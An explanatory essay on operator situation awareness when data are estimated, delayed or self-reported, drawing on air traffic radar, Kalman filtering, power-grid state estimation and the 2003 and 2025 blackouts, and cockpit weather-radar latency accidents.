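# Situation awareness when operators work from estimated, delayed or self-reported data

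## What situation awareness is, and how data reach the operator

Situation awareness is knowledge of a changing situation. It involves perceiving the elements that matter, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, trace the idea to the late 1980s, when researchers wanted to improve fighter pilots' performance. Air traffic control, where controllers already called it "the picture," adopted the idea soon afterwards, and medicine, driving and nuclear power followed.

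Most operators (the people or automated systems that act on the data they receive) never see the thing they are responsible for. A controller watches a screen, and a plant operator watches gauges. Someone supervising an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) often has little to go on except the agent's own written account of its work. If the data are wrong, the operator's picture of the situation will be wrong too, unless the operator has a reason to doubt the data.

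### From the aircraft to the picture

An en route controller, who handles aircraft cruising between airports, sees each aircraft as a symbol on a screen. A small tag beside the symbol might show a call sign, an altitude of 34,000 feet and a ground speed of 480 knots. The aircraft's actual position, height and speed at that moment are its true state, which nobody in the control room has direct access to.

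Data reach the controller through several steps. A sensor, on the ground or on the aircraft, measures a physical quantity, such as the delay of a radio echo or the pressure of the outside air. Software turns the measurement into a position, usually by combining it with earlier measurements and a model of how aircraft move. This smooths out noise and also produces the ground speed, which radar software typically works out from successive positions. A network carries the result to the control center, where a display system draws it. The controller glances at the symbol, among a dozen others, and then relies on a memory of it that starts to go out of date as soon as they look away.

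An error at any link tends to pass down the chain with nothing to indicate it. If the pressure sensor is 500 feet off, the tag on the screen looks just as precise as it would with a correct reading.

The kind of surveillance determines how much of the chain lies inside the aircraft. Primary radar, the oldest kind, needs no equipment on board, so it can detect an aircraft whose electrical system has failed. The antenna sends out a pulse, and the airframe reflects it. The delay gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. But the echo doesn't identify the aircraft, ordinary civil primary radar doesn't measure height, and rain and flocks of birds also reflect pulses.

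Secondary radar needs a working transponder, a radio on the aircraft that replies when the ground antenna interrogates it. Ground equipment measures the distance and bearing from the reply, but it relies on the transponder to report the identity code and altitude. A secondary radar symbol can therefore appear in the right place on the map with the wrong altitude beside it.

With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), the aircraft also determines its own position, normally by satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system). It broadcasts this position about twice a second, together with its identity, altitude and velocity, and a ground station only has to receive the signal. The aircraft needs a working transmitter and navigation source, and the navigation source must be accurate because a false position reaches the ground in the same format as a true one. The aircraft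 must also be transmitting. The Army helicopter in the January 2025 midair collision over Washington was not transmitting ADS-B, although radar still showed it.

Many control centers feed data from all of these sensors into one tracker, which draws a single symbol for each target. The controller may not know which sensor the symbol is based on at a given moment.

That symbol can depart from the true state under three conditions, and the rest of the subject turns on keeping them apart.

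- **Estimated state:** a value that someone or something calculated from measurements and a model, without observing it directly. The ground speed on the tag is one.
- **Delayed state:** a value that was true earlier. What counts is the age of the data, the time since the displayed value was true, and a fresh-looking screen can hide it. A long-range radar antenna takes about 12 seconds to turn once. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 1.6 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the five miles that US en route controllers normally keep between aircraft at the same height, and redrawing the screen every second does nothing to shorten the gap.
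- **Self-reported state:** information about a thing's state that the thing itself, or its crew, supplies. Almost every altitude a controller reads is a self-report, whichever radar supplied the position.

A single symbol on a controller's display can easily be estimated, self-reported and delayed at once. With ADS-B, the receiver on board estimates the aircraft's position from the timing of satellite signals, and the aircraft then broadcasts that position itself. By the time the controller looks, the aircraft has moved. This is nearly always harmless, and air traffic control as it exists would be impossible without such data. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because the remedies differ. Faster updates fix a delay, for example, but they don't correct a false self-report.

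### Endsley's three levels

The standard model of a controller's situation awareness is by the engineer Mica Endsley. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, applied it by interviewing eight experienced controllers, then instructors at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, about the goals of the job, the decisions each goal requires and the information needed for each decision. The model has three levels. Perception is taking in raw elements such as call signs, altitudes, headings, weather and requests from pilots. Comprehension is combining those elements to understand what they mean for the controller's goals, for instance noticing that an aircraft has strayed from its assigned route. Projection is predicting what will happen next, such as where each aircraft will be in five minutes and what airspace will be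 free.

Each level can fail even when the one below it succeeds. A perception failure can be a misheard number, as when a pilot reads back the wrong altitude and the controller does not catch it. An analysis cited by Endsley and Rodgers found such problems in 20 percent of operational errors (cases where a controller allows less than the required separation). In a comprehension failure, the controller reads 31,400 feet correctly but does not register that the aircraft was cleared only to 31,000. In a projection failure, the controller might expect an aircraft to keep climbing at its present rate and pass safely above crossing traffic, but the climb slows.

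A controller can reach the highest level, projection, and then lose the lowest, perception. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had foreseen the possible conflict, but then became absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped watching, and did not mention it to the colleague who took over the position. One of the pilots avoided the collision at the last moment with a maneuver that injured twenty-four people.

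*Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) summarizes 33 incidents, drawn from a voluntary reporting system, in which controllers had problems with situation awareness. Perception accounted for 69 percent of the problems, comprehension for 19 percent and projection for 12 percent. In about half of the perception errors, the controller failed to look at available data, most often because of distraction by another task. Because people choose what to report to such a system, these percentages are a rough guide at best.

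At the level of perception, the classification behind those numbers lists data that were unavailable, hard to detect, unobserved, misperceived or forgotten. It has no entry for false data that the controller read correctly from the screen. The closest item is in the 1994 analysis, which includes the controller's confidence in the accuracy of each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, speed and heading among the things a controller needs, and files it under comprehension. That seems the right place for it, because a controller who has perceived "34,000" must also understand where the number came from to know how far to believe it. The analysis set out what controllers would ideally like to know but did not cover how they would find it out.

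### Measuring the picture

Researchers can't observe a mental picture, so they ask about it. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where each aircraft is, how high it is and which pairs are about to come too close. The score is based on how well the answers match the simulation's record.

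Endsley and Rodgers adapted this for twenty working controllers at the Atlanta en route center, who watched replays of fourteen real operational errors. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error and froze twice, two minutes before the error and when it happened. On average, about thirteen aircraft were present. The controllers placed two-thirds of them on a blank map, an average of 9.6 miles from their true positions, which is nearly double the minimum separation. Of the aircraft they reported, they had the altitude right to within 300 feet for 60 percent and the speed right to within 10 knots for 28 percent. Yet they identified 86 percent of the pairs that had lost separation or were about to, and that figure did not fall as traffic grew, though most of the others did.

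The controllers were watching someone else's traffic, which may have weakened their memory of it, and some of the distance error may come from aircraft that moved while the controller was looking elsewhere. Still, the pattern makes sense, because controllers focus on the aircraft that might collide and let their knowledge of the others become outdated.

SAGAT freezes the simulation and blanks the screen, so it can test whether controllers remember a call sign when they only need to know where to look for it. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, therefore compared SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the screen on and times the answer. Their twelve participants, all instructors, took the questions over a telephone line while controlling simulated traffic. They needed almost ten seconds to pick up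 and about four more to answer.

A controller with good situation awareness may still answer slowly when busy, so response times can be misleading. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of fourteen earlier reviews, reports that SPAM scores correlate with workload and that people can put off a question until a quiet moment. It also reports that SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, compared with 64 percent for SPAM. Researchers' expectations are sometimes wrong, so these percentages overstate the accuracy of any method that tends to confirm them.

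Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier than testing it, but much less accurate. The usual instrument is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SART ratings had no significant correlation with SAGAT or SPAM scores in most of the studies that compared them. The ratings follow confidence and workload instead, and people whose task happened to turn out well may rate their awareness higher afterwards, whatever they knew at the time.

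The instructors whom Durso and colleagues tested rated their awareness at 45 on a scale that ended at 51. In other scenarios of the same experiment, the researchers planted errors, such as a pilot who did not follow an instruction or a colleague who entered a wrong route that then appeared on the radar screen. The instructors caught about half of these errors. Those who reported more understanding had left more necessary actions undone when the scenario stopped. This last result is tentative because it rests on twelve people and a lenient statistical threshold. The researchers suggest that the instructors may have understood the present situation very well but neglected what came next.

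An operator can be confident in a wrong picture of the situation because people rate the picture they have, and nothing in it shows that an aircraft is missing. False data make the error even harder to notice. A controller who reads a false altitude correctly has not been careless, and everything else on the screen may be consistent with it.

A freeze test might not detect this either. The Atlanta study scored controllers' answers against the recorded computer data, in effect the same data that had driven their screens, so a controller who reported a false altitude from the screen would have been marked correct. To test whether operators notice bad data, an experimenter has to make the display differ from the truth on purpose, as the planted wrong route roughly did. None of the three measures, SAGAT, SPAM or SART, predicted how many planted errors an instructor working alone would catch.

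### Does the concept explain anything?

After an accident, investigators can always list available facts that the operator did not take in. They often call this gap a "loss of situation awareness" and give it as the cause. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Sidney Dekker argues that the phrase explains nothing and means only that the investigator now knows more than the operator did then. The reasoning is also circular, because the error is used as evidence of the lost awareness that is supposed to explain it.

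Dekker's deeper worry is that a term researchers introduced to improve equipment has become a way to blame the people who operate it. By his account, 85 percent of the reports that Australia's transport safety investigators produced in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness, and prosecutors in a criminal case over two deaths cited such a loss as grounds for negligence.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley reviews the criticisms of her model and concludes that they rest on misreadings of it. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) introduced the debate between Endsley and Dekker in an editorial, *Situation awareness*. According to their summary, she answers Dekker that the concept has a theory behind it, helps to diagnose what is wrong with a design, and can be used without implying that the operator is at fault.

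Both sides have a point, depending on when awareness is assessed. The reasoning is circular when the accident itself is the only evidence of poor awareness. This casts doubt on much of the field's statistics, including Endsley's finding that 88 percent of major airline accidents associated with pilot error involved a problem with situation awareness, because whoever classified those accidents already knew how they ended. A freeze test two minutes before an error avoids this problem because it produces a score before anyone knows the outcome, so researchers can then check whether the score predicts performance.

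Measured situation awareness does predict performance, though less well than Endsley reported. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined 38 of the papers in her synthesis and found that she had averaged only the statistically significant or nearly significant results, which excluded 124 of the 241 correlations in those papers. Including all of them lowers the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring these figures shows that measured awareness accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in performance, rather than 21 percent. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also finds a moderate positive link. So researchers can measure situation awareness and test claims about it, which is more than Dekker allows, but a correlation of 0.29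 is weak support for naming lost awareness as the cause of any particular crash.

Other researchers accept much of Dekker's argument but keep the term. Salmon, Walker and Stanton, whose position Carsten and Vanderhaegen also summarize, would study situation awareness across the whole system, including equipment, rather than in one person's head. This approach suits cases of bad data fairly well. When a controller correctly reads a false altitude and acts on it, the fault lies earlier, in a sensor, a calculation or a transmission, but the phrase "loss of situation awareness" attributes it to the controller.

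## Estimated state: when a calculated value stands in for an observation

Power grid operators, like air traffic controllers, rely on software that combines measurements with a model, partly because some quantities have no sensor. The resulting estimate is usually better than any single reading, but it can go wrong in ways that a raw reading can't.

### Predict, compare, correct

Most aircraft trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. For example, a radar might be tracking an aircraft that is flying directly away from it at 480 knots and was last estimated to be 97 km away. The aircraft should cover about 3 km during one 12-second turn of the antenna, so its predicted distance is 100 km. If this prediction has a typical error of 2 km, its variance, which is the square of that error, is 4 km².

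The radar then measures 103 km. Its designers have assigned it a variance of 1, or a typical error of 1 km. (Real radars do far better, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) The filter moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measurement. The fraction of the way is the gain, which depends on how the two variances compare:

- gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
- estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (103 − 100) = 102.4 km
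- new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

If the radar were poor, with a variance of 16, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 100.6 km. Either way, the new variance is smaller than that of the prediction or the radar measurement, because the new estimate combines information from both. The next prediction starts from this estimate.

The formula for the new variance does not use the 103 km reading, so any other reading would also have given 0.8. The reported uncertainty therefore depends entirely on the designers' assumptions about the radar and the aircraft, and it is only as accurate as those assumptions.

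Now suppose that the aircraft really was at 100 km and flies on exactly as the model predicts, but that the radar adds 3 km to every range it measures. Leaving out random noise, the filter gives these results:

| Readings so far | Actual error of the estimate (km) | Typical error the filter reports (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.10 |

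After a hundred readings, the estimate is off by thirty times its reported typical error. A real tracker adds some variance at each prediction to allow for maneuvers, so its reported uncertainty levels off instead of shrinking toward zero, but the estimate still settles 3 km from the true value.

Comparing the measurements with the predictions would not reveal the problem. The first measurement differs from its prediction by 3 km, which is unremarkable given the assumed variances. The difference falls to 0.6 km for the second measurement and to less than 0.1 km for the tenth because the predictions come to include the radar's error.

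### Noise, bias, a wrong model and missing measurements

Noise is the part of a measurement's error that varies randomly from one reading to the next, and bias is the part that stays the same. Averaging removes most of the noise, and the Kalman filter is very good at this, but averaging does not reduce bias. The altimeter error aboard the Army helicopter in the Washington collision was mostly bias.

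A wrong model shows up differently in the data. Suppose the radar is accurate but the aircraft slows down and covers 1 km less per turn of the antenna than the model predicts. After ten readings the estimate is 4.6 km too far out, and the filter still reports a typical error of 0.31 km. This time the tenth measurement falls about 5 km short of its prediction, nearly five times the expected difference, so a routine check would catch the error. Engineers guard against such errors by assuming that the model is less reliable than they think it is. This raises the gain, which makes the estimate fluctuate more with the noise.

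When measurements stop arriving, the tracker can only keep predicting, which radar engineers call coasting. A properly designed filter reports a growing variance as it coasts, but many displays show the estimate without the variance, so a coasted position can look much like a measured one unless the designers give it a different symbol.

### Whether the measurements can determine the state

Sometimes the measurements are compatible with more than one state, and calculation cannot determine which is correct. Engineers call a state observable if the available measurements, taken over time and combined with the model, are enough to determine it.

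In the simple case of the biased radar, the filter cannot separate a constant bias from the range, even if it is set up to estimate both, because every reading gives only their sum. A reading of 103 km fits a range of 100 km with a bias of 3 km just as well as a range of 102 km with a bias of 1 km. An independent source would separate them, such as a second radar that does not share the first one's error.

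Some researchers have applied observability, a property of sensors and models, to people. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) treat the display as the set of measurements and the operator as the estimator. They assume that an operator with situation awareness can work out the displayed values, how fast those values are changing, and combinations of these. They then ask whether this is enough for the operator to recover the present values and rates of change of the quantities the task depends on. This gives a mathematical counterpart to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection.

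In one example, a robot moves along a line, carrying a camera that can turn, and the operator must keep the robot's speed above a minimum. The operator can work out the speed from a display of position, because speed is the rate at which position changes. With a display of acceleration, the operator would also need to know the starting speed. The camera's heading gives no information about the robot's speed.

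To turn this into a test, Vinod and colleagues define a user information index, which counts the independent dimensions of the robot's state that an operator could reconstruct from a given display. The index is 3 for position alone (which yields position, speed and acceleration), 2 for speed and 1 for acceleration. A display passes if adding the task's own quantity, here speed, would not raise the index. Adding speed to the acceleration display raises it from 1 to 2, so that display fails. Twelve of the fifteen possible displays pass. The designer then picks the smallest display that passes and meets a minimum index, which is set higher for operators who trust the automation less. The researchers also applied the method to a standard test model of a power grid with 118 nodes, which is too large for a designer to choose a display by intuition.

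The test is useful for rejecting displays, because a display that fails it leaves out something the operator needs, however well designed the screen is. A pass is weaker evidence that the display is adequate. Few people can work out an acceleration by watching a position readout, and Vinod and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider how the information is presented. A more serious limitation when data may be wrong is that the method assumes the displayed numbers follow from the true state in a known way, so a gauge with a 3 km bias passes just as a good one does. The method adjusts for operators who trust too little, but Vinod and colleagues leave those who trust too much for later work.

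Unreliable indicators fit more easily into a framework from logic. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, start from the situations an operator can't tell apart given the information available. The operator knows something only if it holds in all of them. They ask that an operator's knowledge be sound, meaning true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognize when the system is in a bad state. One of their examples is a car's warning light for low brake fluid. While a reliable light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level, though not whether it is leaking. If the light may be broken, the driver doesn't know even that, because the light would also be off if the fluid were low and the bulb dead.

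### How power grids test for bad data

Grid operators rely heavily on estimation. Meters at substations report voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers every few seconds. A program called a state estimator finds the voltages across the whole network that best fit all the readings, given a model of which lines are in service. From those voltages it calculates the flow on every line, including lines with no working meter. A second program, contingency analysis, uses this estimate to calculate what would happen if any one line or generator failed.

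A grid normally has more meters than it needs, so their readings can be checked against each other. For example, power might arrive at a substation on two lines and leave on a third. If the incoming lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts (MW), the outgoing line carries 100 MW, ignoring losses. A meter on each line gives three measurements of only two unknowns, because the outgoing flow must equal the sum of the incoming flows.

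Suppose the first meter fails and reads 90. The first two readings, 90 and 40, no longer add up to the third, 100. The best fit is 80, 30 and 110, which leaves a difference, or residual, of 10 MW for each reading. If each meter has a typical error of 2 MW, each residual is five times the typical error. The usual test divides each residual by the typical error, squares the results and adds them up, which gives 75. Noise alone would push that sum above 6.6 only one time in a hundred, so the program reports bad data.

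The program can't identify which meter is at fault, because all three residuals are the same size. If another meter on the first line read 60, the program could identify the faulty one, drop it and solve again. It therefore needs one spare measurement to detect a bad reading and more than one to identify it.

If an attacker adds 30 MW to the first and third meters, the readings become 90, 40 and 130. These still add up, so the residuals are zero even though the estimate is 30 MW wrong. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described the general case in 2009. The readings are z = Hx plus noise, where x is the state and H is the model that converts a state into the readings it should produce. To move the estimate by exactly c, an attacker adds Hc to the readings, which leaves the residuals unchanged. The false readings pass the test because they fit a possible state of the grid, which is all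 the test checks.

An attacker needs to know the model fairly well and to control the right meters, and most demonstrations have been simulations. The defense, at least in this simplified linear form, is to keep enough meters out of the attacker's reach to make the state observable from those meters alone. Any false state will then contradict at least one of them.

The same kind of error can go undetected without an attacker. If a wrong conversion factor in shared software makes all three meters read 10 percent high, they show 66, 44 and 110 instead of 60, 40 and 100, and the first two readings still add up to the third. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong together. Agreement among the meters is weak evidence that they are correct if a single mistake could have produced it.

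### Ohio, August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw FirstEnergy and neighboring utilities and ran the regional state estimator.

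At about 12:15 that estimator returned a solution that fitted the measurements too poorly to use. A line in Indiana was out of service, but the model still included it because nobody had yet linked its status to the estimator. To find the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the line's status by hand and had a good solution by about 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

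Someone noticed at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped (disconnected automatically), and the estimator failed again for the same reason. An engineer correctly suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service. They kept trying to get a solution on that assumption until the operator called PJM, the neighboring grid coordinator, and learned that the line was out. Once the line's status was corrected, the estimator and the contingency analysis produced results at 15:41.

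The model was wrong, and the mismatch revealed this, as the theory predicts. But a mismatch shows only that the model and the measurements disagree, not where. People had to find the source of the disagreement, and one of them was sure of something false about a breaker.

FirstEnergy's control room had a worse problem, because its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. No one can watch thousands of values at once, so grid operators depend on alarms to notice changes. The rest of the system went on collecting valid data and passing them to MISO and the neighboring utility AEP. FirstEnergy's own operators could also have seen the correct readings, but on screens they had no reason to open. They heard no alarms and believed that the grid was in order, as in Moses and Shamo's example of the brake light with a dead bulb.

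There were many clues that something was wrong. Remote terminals stopped working from 14:20. The main server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, after which screens that normally refreshed within 3 seconds sometimes took as long as 59. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid value and drew flat lines. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. The computer staff were paged automatically when the servers failed. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that all its processes were running, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff didn't ask the control room about them.

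People outside the control room kept calling to report problems. At 14:32 AEP asked about a shared line that had tripped and come back five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator, who had no alarm for it, dismissed the report as either inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched overgrown trees and went out, though none was carrying more than its rated load. MISO and PJM called about overloads, and the Perry nuclear plant called about what looked like line trips nearby. The operators judged these reports against their own picture of the grid, which was an hour old, and trusted that picture over the reports. At 15:42 one of them finally told the computer staff that the alarms were not working.

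MISO could have helped more than it did. It received the breaker signals when the first line tripped at 15:05, but its software did not link them to the loss of a line, and without the estimator it could not calculate the effect of the next failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's simulations show that a working analysis would have flagged trouble from that moment. It is less clear whether this would have prevented the blackout, because MISO's operators would have had to notice the result and persuade a control room that was already discounting such calls. AEP saw an overload coming on the third line and asked PJM at 15:35 to arrange relief, unaware that the second line had failed three minutes earlier. They were still discussing the options when the third line failed. The investigators also blame poor tree trimming and FirstEnergy's weak understanding of its own system,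 which are not data problems.

FirstEnergy's operators were also estimating, in a sense. They treated the absence of an alarm as a measurement and gave it more weight than reports by telephone. That would often have been reasonable with a working alarm system. The designers could have changed the outcome at little cost by adding an alarm that sounded when the alarm software stopped.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

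On the Iberian peninsula, some of the measurements did not exist, whereas in Ohio the operators had measurements they didn't look at. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on April 28, 2025, in the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts and presented the results in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

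The panel found no single cause. Voltage in Spain rose quickly, and generators disconnected to prevent damage. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that does no useful work but raises or lowers voltage. When they disconnected, they stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

Some of the lost generation came from rooftop solar panels. Spanish rules require real-time data only from generators of 1 MW or more, so grid operators had no live data from smaller ones. They could see the net load of the local distribution grids, which rose by roughly 317 MW in the last minute before the first large disconnection, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's report.

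Net load is consumption minus local generation, so the meter reading alone cannot separate a rise in consumption from a fall in generation. Rooftop solar systems may have switched off because of the high voltage, or people may have used more electricity. Higher voltage itself also makes some equipment draw more power. The panel's first report, in October 2025, left open whether the 317 MW was lost solar output, extra demand or both, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

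The final report attributes part of the 317 MW rise in net load to rooftop systems. The direct evidence comes from the makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Power Magazine mentions data from two manufacturers, while ENTSO-E's briefing mentions one and labels the loss an estimate. The Spanish regulator CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), citing an earlier government inquiry, counts all 317 MW as lost generation from units under 1 MW, within a total of 525 MW of small losses. The panel's more careful wording is preferable because nobody measured the rooftop panels, and a rise in net load does not by itself measure lost solar output.

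The role of rooftop solar should not be overstated. Three groups of larger plants, totaling about 2,000 MW, disconnected within about twenty seconds, and most of the causes the panel lists concern voltage control. Even a perfect live view of rooftop solar would have given operators less than a minute's warning. Shunt reactors, which could have lowered the voltage, had to be switched by hand, and about 42 percent of their capacity was still disconnected at 12:32.

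Another gap in the data probably mattered more. According to pv magazine's report on the same findings, operators could not see in real time the difference between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Several large conventional plants met their required values less than 75 percent of the time. An operator who assumed those plants were complying would have overestimated the grid's protection against rising voltage.

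The expert panel wants operators and manufacturers to urgently study small, unmonitored generators. CNMC suggests considering whether to require real-time data from some generators smaller than 1 MW, using cheaper equipment than the grid operator now demands, if the benefits justify the cost. The Spanish government has proposed estimating output less directly, from the combined data of a sample of households and businesses with their own solar systems. Installers, inverter makers and data platforms would supply the data. CNMC has reservations about requiring this of companies outside the electricity sector, especially if it costs them money. The proposal would give grid operators a much better estimate of rooftop output than they have now, though the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the sample represents other rooftop systems.

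## Delayed state: acting on what was true earlier

Delayed data were correct earlier, so they don't look wrong. Operators acting on them therefore need to know how old they are.

### How old the data are

Suppose a long-range radar has a rotating antenna that observes each aircraft every 12 seconds (the sensing interval). Its data take 2 seconds to reach the control center, including any processing on the way (the transmission delay), and the screen redraws every second (the refresh interval). The age of the data on the screen depends on all three and changes from moment to moment.

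In this example, a position is 2 to 3 seconds old when it first appears. It stays on the screen for about a dozen redraws and can be 15 seconds old by the time the next position replaces it.

If the display doesn't project the aircraft's motion forward, the position error is at most the aircraft's speed multiplied by the age of the data. At 480 knots, that is 1.6 nautical miles after 12 seconds, 2 after 15 seconds and 80 after ten minutes.

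Projection helps a great deal over short periods. If an airliner banked into an ordinary turn just after the radar observed it, a straight-line projection would be off by a little under 0.2 miles after 12 seconds, while the last observed position would be off by 1.6 miles. But the error from an unexpected turn at first grows with the square of the observation's age, so doubling the age roughly quadruples the error.

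The standard measure of how out of date received information is, among communications engineers, is the age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the present time and u(t) is the time at which the source produced the freshest update received so far. The age rises by one second every second until a newer update arrives, then drops to the time that update spent in transit, so its graph has a sawtooth shape.

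With regular updates and a constant delay, the average age of the data is the delay plus half the interval between updates. For the radar, leaving out the redrawing, the 2-second delay plus half the 12-second interval gives 8 seconds. Irregular updates raise the average age. If they came alternately 2 and 22 seconds apart, the average interval would still be 12 seconds, but the average age would rise to about 12 seconds because most of the time falls within the long gaps.

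Sending updates more often can also make the data older, if the updates have to queue for a slow link. In the simplest model, a source produces updates at random moments and the link takes one second, on average, to deliver each. The average age of the data is 3.5 seconds when the source sends one update every two seconds, but about 10 seconds when it sends nine every ten seconds, because updates queue behind earlier ones. Yates and colleagues point out that in such a case the source can keep the receiver better informed by sending updates less often.

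How much harm a delay does depends on what the operator is watching. A ten-minute-old position for a parked aircraft is still correct. In systems that settle after a disturbance, the error of the best estimate levels off as the data age, but in unstable systems it grows exponentially.

### Weather radar in the cockpit

Pilots of small aircraft can display images from NEXRAD (Next-Generation Radar), the U.S. network of ground weather radars. Each radar takes several minutes to scan the sky at a series of angles. A service provider combines data from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and transmits it to the aircraft. The cockpit display shows the picture's age in minutes.

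That age counts from when the provider made the mosaic, not from when the radars observed the weather. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2012), which investigates aviation accidents, warned in a safety alert that the weather shown is always older than the indicated age, and that in extreme cases the oldest data in the mosaic can be 15 to 20 minutes older. A new mosaic may contain no new data from some radars.

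A storm moving at 40 knots covers two-thirds of a nautical mile each minute. If the data are one minute old, as the age indicator reads, the storm is about 0.7 nautical miles from its displayed position. If they are actually 16 to 21 minutes old, it is 11 to 14 nautical miles from that position. The pilot's own position comes from satellite navigation and is nearly current, so the screen shows where the aircraft is now relative to where the storm was earlier.

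The alert describes two fatal accidents. On the night of December 19, 2011, a single-engine Piper broke up in the air near Bryan, Texas, killing the pilot and four passengers. The pilot had been using the NEXRAD display to look for a way around a line of storms. For the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a meteorologist compared the cockpit image with the radar records. At the end of the flight, the weather on the display was 8 minutes and 22 seconds old, while the age indicator should have read one minute. The airplane was in a very strong rain shower, but the display would have shown the line of showers a mile east of its path.

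Nearby storms were moving at 45 knots, so they would have traveled about 6 miles in that time. The radar records also show new rain forming along the southern side of the line. When a storm forms where there was none, the error can be larger than the storm's speed multiplied by the age of the data. In another fatal crash, the NTSB found that a shower had developed near the site just as the accident happened, so a cockpit image was very unlikely to show it.

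A Houston air traffic controller told the pilot about heavy weather several times. Two minutes before radar contact ended, the controller warned that the airplane was heading straight into it. The NTSB listed the encounter with severe weather as the probable cause and the pilot's reliance on outdated weather information as a contributing factor.

The evidence that the display contributed is weaker in the other accident. On March 25, 2010, a medical helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, killing the pilot and two flight nurses. According to the NTSB alert, the display received one image during the flight, labeled about 1 minute old although the weather it showed was about 5 minutes old. The image put the severe weather about 7 miles from the helicopter's base, but the weather was just crossing the base.

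But the pilot already knew that a storm was coming and had decided to race it. The NTSB's probable cause statement, reprinted in accidents.app's *Brownsville, TN, USA*, cites that decision and does not mention the display. The NTSB's account also describes an error of projection. A colleague watching radar on a computer at the base estimated that the front was moving at about 25 miles per hour, but the line of thunderstorms was moving at 61 knots, or 70 miles per hour. With the speed estimate that far off, knowing the age of the storm's displayed position would have been of limited use in working out where the storm was.

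Years of warnings have not ended such accidents. Aviation Week counted 13 in the NTSB's database in which NEXRAD was part of the analysis, and in several the pilot had misread the display. In March 2020, near Bishop, Georgia, a pilot turned down a controller's suggested heading because the display showed a gap in the storms. The line was moving at 25 knots and the image may have been ten minutes old, enough time for the gap to move 4 miles. The crash killed all three people on board. A count of accidents leaves out pilots who used the same display to avoid storms, so it doesn't show that pilots would be safer without it. The indicator is still badly designed, because it misleads careful pilots who check the age of the data.

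### Correcting the same error twice

Delay does more harm when the operator is steering. Suppose someone is driving a vehicle by remote control, and it has been running 1 meter to the right of its lane's center. Once a second, the driver looks at the screen and shifts the vehicle to cancel the full offset shown there. The table gives the vehicle's true offset in meters, with positive numbers to the right.

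| Second | No delay | 1-second delay | 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

In all three cases the first correction brings the vehicle to the center. But with a one-second delay, the screen still shows it a meter to the right, so the driver makes the same correction again and pushes it a meter to the left. It then swings from side to side indefinitely. With a two-second delay, the swings get larger. The driver could avoid this by making smaller corrections. With the one-second delay, correcting by a quarter of the visible offset each time prevents any overshoot, but the vehicle takes longer to return to the center.

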